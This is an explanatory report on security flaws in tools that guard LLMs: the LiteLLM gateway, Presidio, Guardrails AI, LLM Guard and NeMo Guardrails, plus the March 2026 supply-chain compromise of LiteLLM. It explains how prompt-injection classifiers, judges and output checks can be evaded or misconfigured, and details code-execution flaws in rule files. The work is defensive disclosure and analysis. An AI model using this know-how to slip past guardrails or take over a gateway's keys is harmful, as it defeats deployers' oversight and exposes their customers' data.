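# Security flaws in the tools that guard large language models: libraries, detectors and gateways

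## How guardrail software works and how it can fail

A guardrail is software outside a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that checks, changes or blocks what goes in or comes out. Companies use guardrails to stop manipulative prompts and to keep their customers' personal data from reaching outside providers. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), describes guardrails as a way to monitor and control a model's exchanges without altering its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Many companies also run a gateway, a server that relays all their requests to model providers, holds the keys to their provider accounts, and applies access rules and guardrails along the way.

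Several of the best-known tools are open source. LiteLLM is a gateway that gives a company's applications a single address for reaching OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other providers. Microsoft's Presidio is a detector that finds personally identifiable information (PII), such as names and account numbers, so that other software can mask it. Guardrails AI is a Python library that developers use to attach checks to a model's inputs and outputs. LLM Guard is a library of ready-made scanners for prompts and replies.

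### One request, step by step

Suppose a bank's customer asks its chatbot about a payment and includes her name and card number. The chatbot sends her message to the gateway, which checks the credentials that came with the request and looks up what that account may do before passing the text to the model provider. To do this, the gateway has to store the API keys (passwords that programs use) for every AI provider the organisation deals with, along with the users' roles and permissions, according to Palmer (2026) in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*.

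To detect PII, a gateway running LiteLLM calls Presidio as two separate servers, one that finds personal data and one that replaces it. According to Microsoft's *Presidio* documentation, detection combines fixed patterns, rules, checksums and named entity recognition, a statistical method for guessing which words are names or places. Card numbers are easier to detect than names because they have a known format and a check digit. The deployer, meaning the organisation that runs the guardrail in its own product, chooses for each type of data whether to mask it or block the whole request, and can set a minimum confidence score below which the software ignores a finding. The detector can miss personal data, and it can also flag or label text wrongly. A sample log in LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking* shows the number after the words "Zip code" labelled as a US driving licence.

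The model then receives a message from "[PERSON]" and addresses its reply to "[PERSON]". The gateway can put the real name back before the customer reads the reply, but to do this it has to keep the original values until the reply comes back.

How much Presidio's masking protects customers in LiteLLM depends on settings that are easy to misread. In one mode, Presidio masks only the logs, so the provider still receives the customer's data in full. Another option restores masked names in the reply but does not scan the reply for personal data, and LiteLLM includes a note to warn users about this difference. If a deployer misreads either setting, the guardrail runs without errors but protects less than the deployer thinks.

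The third check looks for prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The customer may submit such text unknowingly, for example by pasting in an email that somebody else wrote. A small model called a prompt-injection classifier scores how likely the text is to contain an attack, and the gateway compares the score with a threshold. If the deployer sets the threshold too low, the gateway blocks honest customers, and if the deployer sets it too high, attacks get through. LiteLLM's *Team Bring-Your-Own Guardrails* lists injection detectors from several companies that a deployer can plug in. It also lists a "judge" option, in which a second language model scores each request or response from 0 to 100 and the gateway blocks or logs any that score below the pass mark.

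After the model answers, an output check examines the answer before the customer sees it. Wang and colleagues call this a last line of defence because it can catch the result of an attack that every earlier check missed. It may also add delay, since it has to wait for the model to write something. They also describe guardrails that monitor the model's internal calculations as it runs. These generally need access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model from a provider does not have.

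### Four kinds of failure

People use the word "failure" for several quite different events in this chain, and the repair depends on which one has happened.

- A software vulnerability is a flaw in code or default settings that lets someone do what the system should forbid. LiteLLM, for instance, lacked a permission check, and as Palmer reports, any account holder could take over the gateway as a result. The maintainer (the person or company that publishes the package) has to fix the code, and every deployer has to install the fix.
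- A supply-chain compromise reaches users through software they trust and install. Guardrails AI had a malicious release in May 2026. The project's own code can be perfectly sound in such a case, because the trouble is in the copy that users download.
- A detection miss is a case in which a working detector fails to flag what it was meant to flag, as when a PII detector overlooks an unusual surname and the name goes to the provider. If an attacker brings the miss about on purpose, it is an evasion.
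- The end of maintenance means that nobody repairs the software any more, though people can still install and run it. LLM Guard is in this position.

Installing every update immediately helps protect against known vulnerabilities, but it also lets a malicious release spread fastest. A deployer who waits a week before updating is less exposed to malicious releases but stays vulnerable to known flaws for longer. Updating can't help deployers who depend on a project that has stopped issuing updates.

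Missed detections differ from other failures because no one expects to eliminate them. Microsoft warns Presidio's users that there is "no guarantee that Presidio will find all sensitive information" and tells them to use additional protections. Presidio's stated limits therefore cover a missed name, but not code execution on the server that runs the detector.

A gateway takeover can also do more damage than a missed attack. If a classifier misses an attack, the deployer is roughly where it would have been without one, apart from any false confidence. But an attacker who takes over the gateway gains keys and permissions that the chatbot never held, which leaves the deployer worse off than with no gateway. That risk should worry people who add safety software, and accuracy tests of a detector will not reveal it.

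### Why a protective component adds attack surface

A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can send it input or influence it. A guardrail adds more of these points, even if its programmers are very careful.

A guardrail has to analyse untrusted text that an application could otherwise pass along unexamined, and this takes extra code. For example, Presidio servers commonly refuse requests above a certain size, such as 1 megabyte, so LiteLLM cuts long texts into overlapping pieces, has each piece analysed and maps the findings back onto the original. This code may be sound, but it exists only because of the guardrail, and its input comes from users. Wang and colleagues raise a related worry that when guardrails give reasons for their verdicts, the added interpretability may itself open new attack surface.

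The seriousness of a flaw also depends on what the component holds and what it may do. A gateway gathers keys, logs and permissions in one place, which makes it both useful and worth attacking. Christopher Jess of the security company Black Duck, whom Palmer quotes, called the LiteLLM flaws "familiar application security failures" and said that centralised access makes gateways a particularly valuable target.

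Older security products have the same problem. Firewalls and remote-access servers sit at the edge of a company's network and control who gets in. CyberScoop (2026) reports that, according to the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, 191 of the 672 products with newly known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 (28%) were network edge devices. The comparison with gateways is imperfect because edge devices usually face the open internet, while a careful deployer can keep a gateway on an internal network. Many edge devices also run code that has changed little in a decade, which isn't true of AI tools. Still, the figures are strong evidence that attackers target protective software.

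Finally, the component brings its own dependencies, meaning other people's software that it needs to run. The Presidio guardrail needs its two extra servers, and a classifier needs a trained model and the libraries that run it. The deployer has to obtain all of these and keep them up to date. LiteLLM's built-in filter avoids most of this because it has no external dependencies, but it works only by patterns and keywords, and its documentation recommends it for cases that don't require a machine-learning model. A deployer who wants to catch names or cleverly worded attacks will usually have to accept more outside code.

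These flaws don't make removing the tools the safe choice. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak (a prompt written to get harmful output that the model should refuse) as successful only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the model still produces the harmful content. Suppose a guardrail lets through one attack in five, and the model produces harmful content for half of the attacks that reach it. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, one attack in ten would succeed, compared with one in two without the guardrail. In practice they are probably related, since an attacker can keep looking for a prompt that gets past both. That would make the benefit smaller than this calculation suggests, but it is unlikely to be zero. A PII detector that misses some names still keeps the others from reaching the provider. If the gateway is removed, each application has to keep its own copy of the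 keys, and nobody can cancel them in one place.

The definition treats a guardrail as a function that only returns "allow" or "block". It therefore covers wrong verdicts but leaves out other software failures, such as leaking a password. Anyone arguing for a particular guardrail has to weigh the attacks it stops against the harm the software itself could do, and assessing each requires different evidence.

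### How a flaw becomes public

Most of the evidence about software flaws comes from coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maintainer, who prepares a fix before the details are published. This lets users protect themselves before attackers know where to look. Cisco Talos, a large team of researchers who do this work, said in 2018 that the aim was to let vendors create patches and protect their customers as soon as possible. The security company Check Point reported the LiteLLM flaws this way. LiteLLM fixed them in version 1.83.9, and Check Point published its account on 13 October 2026.

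The flaw normally receives a CVE, a public identifier for one disclosed software vulnerability. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that sponsors the CVE programme, describes the process in *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. An authorised body, such as a software vendor, an open-source project or a research group, assigns the identifier. It can reserve the identifier before publishing the record, which must contain the identifier, a description and at least one public reference.

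A CVE usually comes with a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10 according to factors such as whether an attacker can work over a network, whether they need an account, and how much damage would follow. It is now less safe to assume that a neutral party worked out the score. The US standards institute, NIST, used to provide its own score for every CVE submitted to its National Vulnerability Database. NIST (2026) announced in April that it would no longer routinely do so where the submitting body had already supplied one, after submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. It also stopped trying to analyse every entry in full. According to The Hacker News (2026), it now prioritises flaws already known to be exploited, software that the federal government uses, and software that meets an official definition of "critical". A small guardrail library could easily fall outside all three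 groups, and then the only score may come from the body that assigned the CVE, which is sometimes the maintainer.

A high score describes what an attacker could do, but it doesn't show whether anyone has done it. CISA lists vulnerabilities known to have been exploited in its KEV catalogue. To be listed, a vulnerability needs a CVE, reliable evidence of exploitation in real attacks, and a clear remedy. Failed attempts count as exploitation, even against a decoy machine set up by researchers, but scanning for vulnerable systems and researchers' demonstrations do not. If a product has reached the end of its life and has no update, the remedy is to take it off the network.

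Under a directive that CISA (2026) issued on 10 June, US federal agencies rank their repairs by whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives. They no longer have to use CVSS scores for ranking. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, reports a three-day deadline for repairing the most dangerous flaws, together with a check for intruders who got in before the repair. CISA recommends the same approach to private companies, but they do not have to follow the directive.

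Attackers can learn where a flaw is from the published fix. Google's threat researchers have found that attackers are getting better at using AI to study patches and exploit the flaws behind them (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). Deployers who haven't updated by the time attackers work out the flaw are more exposed than they were before the fix was published.

### What a count of CVEs can show

CVE counts are a poor way to compare two guardrails, mostly because the count depends on how hard people have looked for flaws.

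The 2026 totals show how strong that effect is. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the year's count passed 100,000 on 13 November, against 48,150 for all of 2025, and that a VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026) adds that many open-source projects are only now getting sustained scrutiny, so part of the rise reflects closer inspection rather than worse software.

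Exploitation has also grown, but sources disagree about how fast. VulnCheck finds that the exploited share of CVEs has held steady at about 1.4%, which would mean that exploited flaws roughly doubled along with the total. Cisco Talos found that published vulnerabilities rose 105% but additions to CISA's KEV catalogue rose only 37% (reported in Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). The two sources are probably counting different things, since the KEV catalogue has strict conditions for entry. By either count, the great majority of CVEs have no known attacks.

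Comparing products by their number of recorded vulnerabilities can rank their risk in the wrong order. *Counting vulnerabilities tells you almost nothing about risk* (Heaton, 2026) compares the Linux kernel, which has 15,006 recorded vulnerabilities, with the operating system of Fortinet's firewalls, which has 284. There is evidence of exploitation for 33 of the Linux vulnerabilities and 24 of the Fortinet ones. Heaton is a consultant who chose a striking pair, and two products can't establish a general rule, but they do show that a longer list need not mean more attacks.

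Another problem with CVE counts for guardrails is that they mainly cover one of the four kinds of failure. A classifier that misses half of all attacks can have no CVEs, and so can a library that nobody has examined or whose maintainer has left and no longer answers reports. A long list does show that people have examined the code and published what they found. The individual records are more useful to a deployer than the total because they usually list the affected versions and the release that contains the fix.

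## Guardrails AI: checking rules that could run as code

The Guardrails AI library has had three disclosed vulnerabilities in its own code. All three came from how it handled files that most developers would take for settings. Two of them let such a file run a program on the developer's machine.

A developer describes what acceptable text looks like, and the library checks each prompt or reply against that description using tests the project calls validators. An example in Guardrails AI's *guardrails-ai*, the project's page on PyPI (the public registry from which most people install Python packages), combines a validator that looks for competitors' names with one that scores each sentence for toxic language. If a reply fails, the library can raise an error, which the application must handle. The library can also get structured data from a model, such as a record with fields for a pet's type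 and name.

Developers can write the description in Python or in RAIL, the project's own format. RAIL is based on XML, a widely used way of labelling data with tags. A RAIL file contains the expected output type, the prompt, and the validators' names and settings.

The validators came mostly from the Guardrails Hub, which Guardrails AI (2024) launched in February 2024 as a place to find, build and share them. Some are trivial, such as one that passes only text of exactly two words. Others load a machine-learning model or call a second language model, and the one for personal data is built on Microsoft's Presidio. Outside developers could contribute validators. Every validator is a Python package, so installing one means installing a program. Until the summer of 2026, developers usually did this with a command in the library that fetched the package from the Hub.

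### Two flaws in reading RAIL files

Natan Nehorai of the security company JFrog found the first flaw, CVE-2024-6961, and JFrog published it in *Guardrails RAIL XXE* (2024) on 21 July 2024. XML lets a document refer to another file, and the program reading the document then inserts that file's contents. Guardrails AI followed such references in RAIL documents, so if a developer loaded a document written by an attacker, it could pull in a private file from the developer's own machine.

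In JFrog's demonstration, the private file became part of the prompt, the model repeated it, and the library returned the reply as validated output. The reply passed the check because the attacker had also written the rules, which required only that the reply be text. By then, the private file had also gone to the model provider.

JFrog rated the flaw medium, at 5.9 out of 10. According to the breakdown in GitLab's *CVE-2024-6961* (2024), the score isn't higher because the attack is hard to carry out and exposes data without letting the attacker change it. The difficulty rating seems fair, because the attacker needs a developer to load the file and some way to see the reply. Version 0.5.0 fixed the flaw, and JFrog offered no workaround for anyone who couldn't upgrade.

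Leo Ring, a research intern at the AI security company HiddenLayer, found the second and more serious flaw, CVE-2024-45858, which let a RAIL file run code. HiddenLayer's *Eval on XML parameters allows arbitrary code execution when loading RAIL file* (2024), published on 18 September 2024, describes it. Validators often need settings, such as a maximum length, and the library passed some of these from the file to a Python function that evaluates text as code. Anyone who loaded a malicious RAIL file therefore ran its author's code with the access of their own account.

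This was a deliberate feature. A comment in the library's source describes these settings as Python expressions, and the surrounding code catches invalid expressions but doesn't limit what valid ones can do.

HiddenLayer scored the flaw 7.8, while the Python community's advisory database lists it at 8.8, as shown in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1432* (2026). The scores differ only because HiddenLayer counted it as a local attack, since the file has to be opened on the victim's machine, and the database lists it as a network attack. Under both ratings, the attack requires an action by the victim.

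Getting the flaw fixed took ten weeks, and most of that time went on reaching the right person. HiddenLayer contacted several of the project's administrators on 8 July and another the next day. On 16 July, Guardrails AI asked for the report to be sent to its general contact address. HiddenLayer's timeline then has no entry until 6 September, when it made a last attempt before publishing. Guardrails AI replied the same day to ask how best to proceed, and released the fix eleven days later in version 0.5.10. Deployers had about a day to install it before HiddenLayer published the details.

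HiddenLayer lists the affected versions as 0.2.9 to 0.5.0, but GitLab's *CVE-2024-45858* (2024) lists all versions from 0.2.9 up to but not including 0.5.10. GitLab's range is almost certainly correct, because HiddenLayer's timeline puts the fix in 0.5.10. The project issued nine numbered releases between 0.5.0 and 0.5.10, and a deployer who checked only HiddenLayer's advisory would have thought them all safe. Deployers who upgraded to 0.5.0 to fix the first flaw were still exposed to the second.

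### An install script chosen by the package

The third flaw, CVE-2026-31233, is in the Hub's installer. When a developer installed a validator, the library fetched a manifest, a file describing the package. The manifest could name a script to run after installation, and the library ran it without proper checks. An attacker who could publish a package on the Hub could run code on the machine of anyone who installed it.

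The record became public on 12 May 2026. An attacker had published a malicious release of the library a day earlier, but that was a separate event. NIST's *CVE-2026-31233 Detail* (2026), the official US entry, doesn't name who found the flaw and lists MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE programme, as its source. NIST had not given the flaw its own score. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026) gives a score of 9.8 out of 10 and lists all versions up to 0.6.7 as affected.

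The three flaws share a design error. In each, the library carried out instructions in a file that looks like configuration, whether to open another file, evaluate an expression or start a script. These features are convenient, since an expression lets a developer compute a setting instead of typing it, and an install script can presumably download a model that the validator needs. But a settings file rarely needs more than numbers, words and lists, and if the program accepts only those, an attacker can't use the file to give it instructions.

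A security reviewer will probably read a project's Python code carefully and skim a file of output rules, but in this library the rules needed to be read just as carefully.

### What an attacker needs first

To exploit any of these flaws, an attacker had to get a file or package to a developer, who then had to load it; typing into a chatbot was not enough. A team that wrote its own RAIL files and kept them with its source code was at little risk from the first two flaws, since anyone able to alter those files could probably have altered the application too.

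The danger was greater for developers who used RAIL files written by other people. In HiddenLayer's scenario, somebody recommends a RAIL file on a forum or in a public code repository, where developers normally find examples. Many developers who would hesitate to run an unknown program would readily open an unknown settings file. The worst case would be an online service that let customers upload RAIL files, because any customer could then run code on its servers without having to trick anyone. It is unclear whether such a service existed.

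The Hub flaw needs a different judgement because a validator is itself a program. A developer who installs a malicious validator and then uses it will run the attacker's code with or without an install script. The script runs the attacker's code earlier, during installation, before the developer has had much chance to read the package, and it may run on a build server that holds other passwords. It is also unclear how closely the company vetted Hub submissions, which determines how hard it would have been to get a malicious validator onto the Hub.

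A score of 9.8 looks too high for the Hub flaw because it assumes the victim need not do anything, while the flaw's description requires the victim to install the malicious package. The Python advisory database's rating of the RAIL flaw is otherwise identical, but it counts the victim's action and comes to 8.8. Snyk, which sells vulnerability scanning, rates the Hub flaw "high", one level below critical, in *guardrails-ai@0.9.3*.

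None of the advisories reports an actual attack through any of the three flaws. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-6961* (2024) records a proof of concept for the first flaw and an assessment that attackers could not automate exploiting it. This is somewhat reassuring, but a developer who ran a hostile file on a laptop might never have noticed or reported the attack.

### Whether anyone fixed the Hub installer

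The vulnerability databases differ on which versions the Hub flaw affects. In June 2026, GitLab listed all versions up to 0.6.7 as affected and said no solution was available. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026) also gives 0.6.7 as the last affected version and lists no fixed version. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-40120 · Unknown · Guardrails Ai* (2026) gives the affected versions as "prior to 0.6.8", which readers could easily take to mean that 0.6.8 fixes the flaw. Snyk lists every version as affected and none as fixed. In Snyk's *guardrails-ai*, the affected versions include 0.10.2, released on 4 June 2026.

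The dates suggest that "through 0.6.7" refers to the version somebody examined rather than the last one before a fix. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026), MITRE reserved the identifier on 9 March 2026. The project released version 0.9.2 a week later, so 0.6.7 was already well out of date. GitLab's entries for both 2024 flaws link to the code changes that fixed them, but its entry for the Hub flaw links to none. The start of the range looks equally imprecise, because OSV marks every version back to 0.1.0 as affected even though the earliest releases are older than the Hub.

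Snyk's listing isn't proof either. A database may mark every version as vulnerable because nobody has reported a fix, without anyone testing the later ones. On balance, there is no good evidence of a fix between 0.6.7 and 0.10.2, so it is safer for a deployer to treat any version that installs from the Hub as vulnerable. In practice, a scanner that relies on OSV's range would pass version 0.10.2, while one that relies on Snyk's would flag it.

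The company eventually retired the whole mechanism. Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.11.0* tells developers to install validators from PyPI with Python's standard tools, and says the private registry behind the Hub command would close on 6 August 2026. The command kept working until then, so upgrading to 0.11.0 did not by itself close the route of attack. Shutting the registry should close it for old versions too, because there would be nowhere to host a malicious package. The guide presents this as a packaging change and does not mention the CVE. The company was also shutting down the servers that ran some validators' models, so cost may have been the reason. In December 2026, the security company Rapid7 still listed the flaw as "thru 0.6.7", with no fix.

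The move reduces the amount of special code in the installer, but developers still have to trust whoever publishes a validator, because it runs as a program inside their application. PyPI lists 76 projects under the company's account, most of them former Hub validators.

### Seven known flaws in a dependency

The library also exposed its users to flaws in other people's code. Guardrails AI can call models through LiteLLM, but it restricts which versions can be used. On 19 May 2026 the open-source scanning project AI PatchLab checked the library's current code. Its report, *guardrails-ai/guardrails* (2026), found that the library accepted only LiteLLM versions below 1.82.6, and that seven published advisories applied to versions in the accepted range. The limit excluded the versions with the fixes. LiteLLM's *17 posts tagged with "security"* confirms that fixes for three of the seven arrived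 in 1.83.0 and for a fourth in 1.83.7.

AI PatchLab did not know why the limit was there. It might have reflected a real incompatibility, or nobody might have looked at it again. The developers might also have wanted to keep out the compromised LiteLLM releases of March 2026. That would have been a reasonable precaution at the time, and LiteLLM had another malicious release in October. But a limit meant to keep out malicious releases will also block security fixes unless someone raises it once safe versions exist.

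How much this mattered depends on how a deployer used LiteLLM. At least four of the seven flaws are in its gateway server, which developers don't need to run if they only want to call a model. Of those four, two require an attacker who already has a valid key to the gateway, and a third affects only gateways with an optional login method switched on. Probably far fewer than seven of the flaws were usable against a typical Guardrails AI user. The risk was more serious for a company that installed Guardrails AI and the LiteLLM gateway in the same Python environment, because Guardrails AI's limit on the LiteLLM version would have kept the gateway at a vulnerable version.

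AI PatchLab judged that nothing it found needed private handling, so it filed a public issue with the project. It called the library's core code unusually tight for its scope. Only about three of the items behind its 17 raw findings seemed worth raising, including a weakness in how the project's publishing process handled a password. The scan did not flag the Hub's install script, but this is weak evidence that the flaw there was fixed, because an automated search for known patterns can easily miss a flaw of that kind.

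A deployer who looked up Guardrails AI in a vulnerability database could still have missed the LiteLLM problem. Snyk's page for the package covers only flaws in the package itself, not in its dependencies. To find the other seven flaws, a deployer had to work out which LiteLLM version Guardrails AI would install and look that up separately.

### NeMo Guardrails and the other NeMo

By contrast, it is easy to overcount the CVEs in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, another open-source toolkit for adding guardrails to chatbots. A search for "NeMo" returns a series of serious vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026, but many of them are in the NeMo Framework, a separate NVIDIA product for building and training models.

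- INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33178* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a code injection flaw in the Framework that scores 7.8 and affects versions before 2.5.0.
- In June 2026 the UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) warned of three high-severity flaws that could let a logged-in attacker run code.
- A flaw in how the Framework reads checkpoints, the files that store a partly or fully trained model, followed in July. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) explains that the victim has to open a malicious file or visit a malicious page.

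In the checkpoint flaw, as in the RAIL one, a file that people think of as data could run code. But it is not evidence about the NeMo Guardrails package. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Nemo-Toolkit package* lists such flaws under "nemo-toolkit", whereas the NeMo Guardrails package is called "nemoguardrails". NeMo Guardrails was still on versions beginning with 0 in late 2026, so a careless search for NeMo versions "before 2.5.0" would flag every one of them.

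The guardrails package has its own entries in vulnerability databases, but the entries differ. Snyk's *nemoguardrails vulnerabilities* shows one high-severity flaw in the listed versions up to 0.9.0 and none from 0.9.1 (July 2024) through 0.17.0 (October 2025). Safety, another company that tracks flaws in Python packages, has an entry under its own numbering, *PVE-2024-64722* (2024), but requires an account to see which versions it covers. Safety created the entry on 31 January 2024, the day version 0.7.0 came out, and its public part quotes release notes about new features. Snyk's flaw was still present in 0.7.0 and several later versions, so the two entries may well describe different problems.

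NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 describe several more recent fixes that appear in neither entry. Previously, if the software could not interpret a content-safety model's verdict, it could treat the check as passed. The server could also report a pass when the requested checks could not run on the messages it had received. Both cases now produce an error. NVIDIA also stopped one part of the server from accepting configurations sent with a request, so a caller must now use one that the server has already loaded. This limits the kind of risk found in Guardrails AI, where a stranger could supply the rules.

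NVIDIA did not label these changes as security fixes or cite a CVE for them. A deployer who follows only vulnerability databases would have had no reason to install them promptly, even though a check that fails but reports success is about as harmful as a guardrail bug can be without giving an attacker access. NeMo Guardrails' release notes are a better guide to what needs updating than its short list of recorded vulnerabilities.

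## LiteLLM: a malicious release that began with a security scanner

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway package to PyPI. Both contained code that stole passwords and keys from machines that ran it. The attackers had almost certainly obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials through Trivy, an open-source scanner that LiteLLM used to check its software for security flaws.

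### From Trivy to PyPI

Most software companies release code through a build pipeline, a series of automatic steps that runs on a server whenever the code changes. The pipeline typically tests the code, scans it for known flaws, packages it and uploads it to a registry such as PyPI. Many projects authorize the upload with a publishing token, a long password that the registry issues to the maintainer. Anyone who holds the token can publish a new version under the project's name.

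Aqua Security publishes Trivy, a security scanner that many projects run in their pipelines. On 19 March, according to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, which Aqua's own release system then sent to the usual download sites. They also changed almost all the version labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub's build service, so pipelines set to use an old, trusted version received malicious code instead. The code collected credentials from each build server and sent them to the attackers. *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (Proulx, 2026) identifies the account they misused as one that Aqua kept for automated tasks.

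The group behind the attack calls itself TeamPCP. Over the next four days it used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of more than 40 packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and to tamper with tools from Checkmarx, another security company. Datadog concluded that each stage reused access or techniques from the one before.

LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy too. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, lists three weaknesses that let the attackers in. The pipeline didn't pin Trivy to a specific version. Its steps all shared one environment. The credentials for publishing to PyPI and other registries were stored in that environment as permanent passwords, so Trivy could read them even though it only needed to read the code.

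The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later, according to the timeline in Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026). They did not change the public source code on GitHub, so a developer who read it before installing would have found nothing wrong.

The evidence for the Trivy link is good but partly circumstantial. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the company's incident report, presents the link only as a belief, in text written within days of the attack. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 2 April after PyPI's staff had worked with the maintainers, treats it as established. The LiteLLM malware also contacted a web address that the attackers had used against Checkmarx the day before, which ties the two attacks to the same group.

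### What the attackers wanted

The malware looked for keys to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts, server login keys, and database passwords. It also took the machine's environment variables, settings where applications commonly store their keys for model providers. According to Datadog, it also looked for cryptocurrency wallets.

A gateway package is an obvious target because gateways store provider keys. LiteLLM was also downloaded more than 95 million times a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), an article from Mozilla.ai. Assured (2026) sees the attack as part of a wider change, in which attackers who once published throwaway packages with misspelled names now target the well-known packages themselves.

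TeamPCP may have attacked LiteLLM because it had stolen LiteLLM's token, rather than because LiteLLM was a gateway. The group's earlier targets were mostly developers' tools, and three days after the LiteLLM attack it published malicious versions of telnyx, a package for telephone services. It seems to have attacked whatever its stolen credentials gave it access to.

The gateways themselves were probably less affected than the headlines implied. Many companies run LiteLLM from its official Docker image, which bundles the gateway with everything it needs. The image used fixed versions of its dependencies and did not take the malicious packages from PyPI, so LiteLLM told those customers that they were safe. The most exposed were developers who installed the package on their own computers, and companies whose build servers fetched the newest version or that built their own gateway that day.

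### Discovery through a crash

A bug in the malware overloaded some of the machines it ran on. After it crashed a computer at the company FutureSearch, Callum McMahon, who worked there, looked for the cause. FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48 UTC, according to Integrity360's timeline. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how McMahon used Anthropic's model Claude to examine a fresh copy of the package in an isolated environment. Claude confirmed that the package was malicious and suggested the address for reporting it to PyPI.

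Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) states that the company's tools detected and blocked both versions within seconds of publication. If so, Sonatype's customers were protected about an hour before FutureSearch discovered the malware, while everyone else depended on somebody noticing it. PyPI eventually received 13 reports from users.

The attackers tried to slow the response. At 12:44 UTC they flooded the public GitHub discussion of the malware with automated comments, and they used a hijacked maintainer's account to close the discussion as "not planned". Proulx found that they also defaced 15 of the organisation's repositories and made 70 private ones public.

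The attackers plainly controlled a maintainer's GitHub account, although LiteLLM's incident report describes its GitHub repository as "not compromised". That description is fair for the package's source code, which the company checked and found clean, but readers could easily conclude from it that the attackers never controlled the account.

### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

Published accounts of how long the releases stayed available range from 40 minutes to three hours. The best figure is probably PyPI's 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, because PyPI ran the quarantine that stopped people installing them. Counted from 10:39 UTC, that puts the start of the quarantine at about 13:11 UTC.

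LiteLLM gives the period as "about 40 minutes", and FutureSearch counted downloads over a 46-minute window. Both are too short. By PyPI's timing, the first report of the malware arrived at about 11:58. A 46-minute window would have ended at 11:25 if it began with the first upload, or at 11:38 if it began with the second.

Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts the quarantine at about 13:38, roughly 27 minutes later than PyPI's figures imply. The reason for the difference is unclear. For a company searching its records, LiteLLM's much wider range is the sensible choice. It runs to 16:00, by which time PyPI and LiteLLM had finished deleting the packages.

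LiteLLM's report offers user-contributed scripts for finding build jobs that installed the malicious versions. The default search stops at 12:44 UTC, and the instructions mention changing the window only for people who run the scripts on a later day. By PyPI's timing, the releases remained available for almost half an hour after that, so a company could have installed the malware at 13:00 UTC, run the search unchanged and found nothing.

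### From downloads to victims

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. Many reports use Daniel Hnyk's lower count for FutureSearch, which Willison (2026) gives as 46,996. The two counts are compatible because Hnyk used PyPI's download data for only the 46-minute window. His count works out at about 1,000 downloads a minute, and PyPI's at about 800.

Neither figure is a count of infected machines, because a build server may download the same package dozens of times a day, and security companies and mirror sites copy new releases automatically. Not every installation led to a theft. Datadog considered 1.82.8 more dangerous because 1.82.7 did nothing until a program used the gateway part of the package.

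Some companies installed LiteLLM without choosing it, because another package they installed depended on it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions. A developer who installed one of those packages that morning could also have installed the malware.

The figure of 500,000 stolen credentials is an Australian Federal Police estimate for TeamPCP's whole campaign. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* gives the full estimate as more than 1,000 organisations affected, over 500,000 credentials stolen and at least 300 gigabytes of data taken. The police have seized devices and are better placed than most to know, but they are also the accusers, and they were still examining the data when they gave the estimate. They did not say how many of the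 credentials came through LiteLLM.

OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) attributes more than 2,500 affected organisations and 434,000 build pipelines to the LiteLLM attack alone. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated. Its count of organisations is more than twice the police figure for the entire campaign. The police figure is a minimum, so the two don't strictly conflict, but the OECD's number needs a traceable source before anyone relies on it.

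The best-documented infection is at FutureSearch. Other companies had good reason not to disclose an infection, and some may not have known they had one. The wider campaign certainly did harm. Some of the affected businesses later faced extortion, according to a July FBI advisory cited in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (Vicens, 2026).

On 26 August 2026, police charged two Perth men, aged 21 and 23, with a combined 14 offences. Police allege that both were "principal participants" who were paid in cryptocurrency (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*).

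### The response

LiteLLM stopped all releases, replaced its publishing credentials and hired Mandiant, Google's security-investigation firm. It also compared its published packages for versions 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the source code they were supposed to contain, and all of them matched. It released a clean version, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt pipeline on 30 March.

LiteLLM told anyone who had installed either release to treat every credential on the machine as stolen and replace it. Datadog gave similar advice and added that software companies should check anything they had recently published from an affected machine. TeamPCP had reached LiteLLM through another supplier's compromised software, a security scanner.

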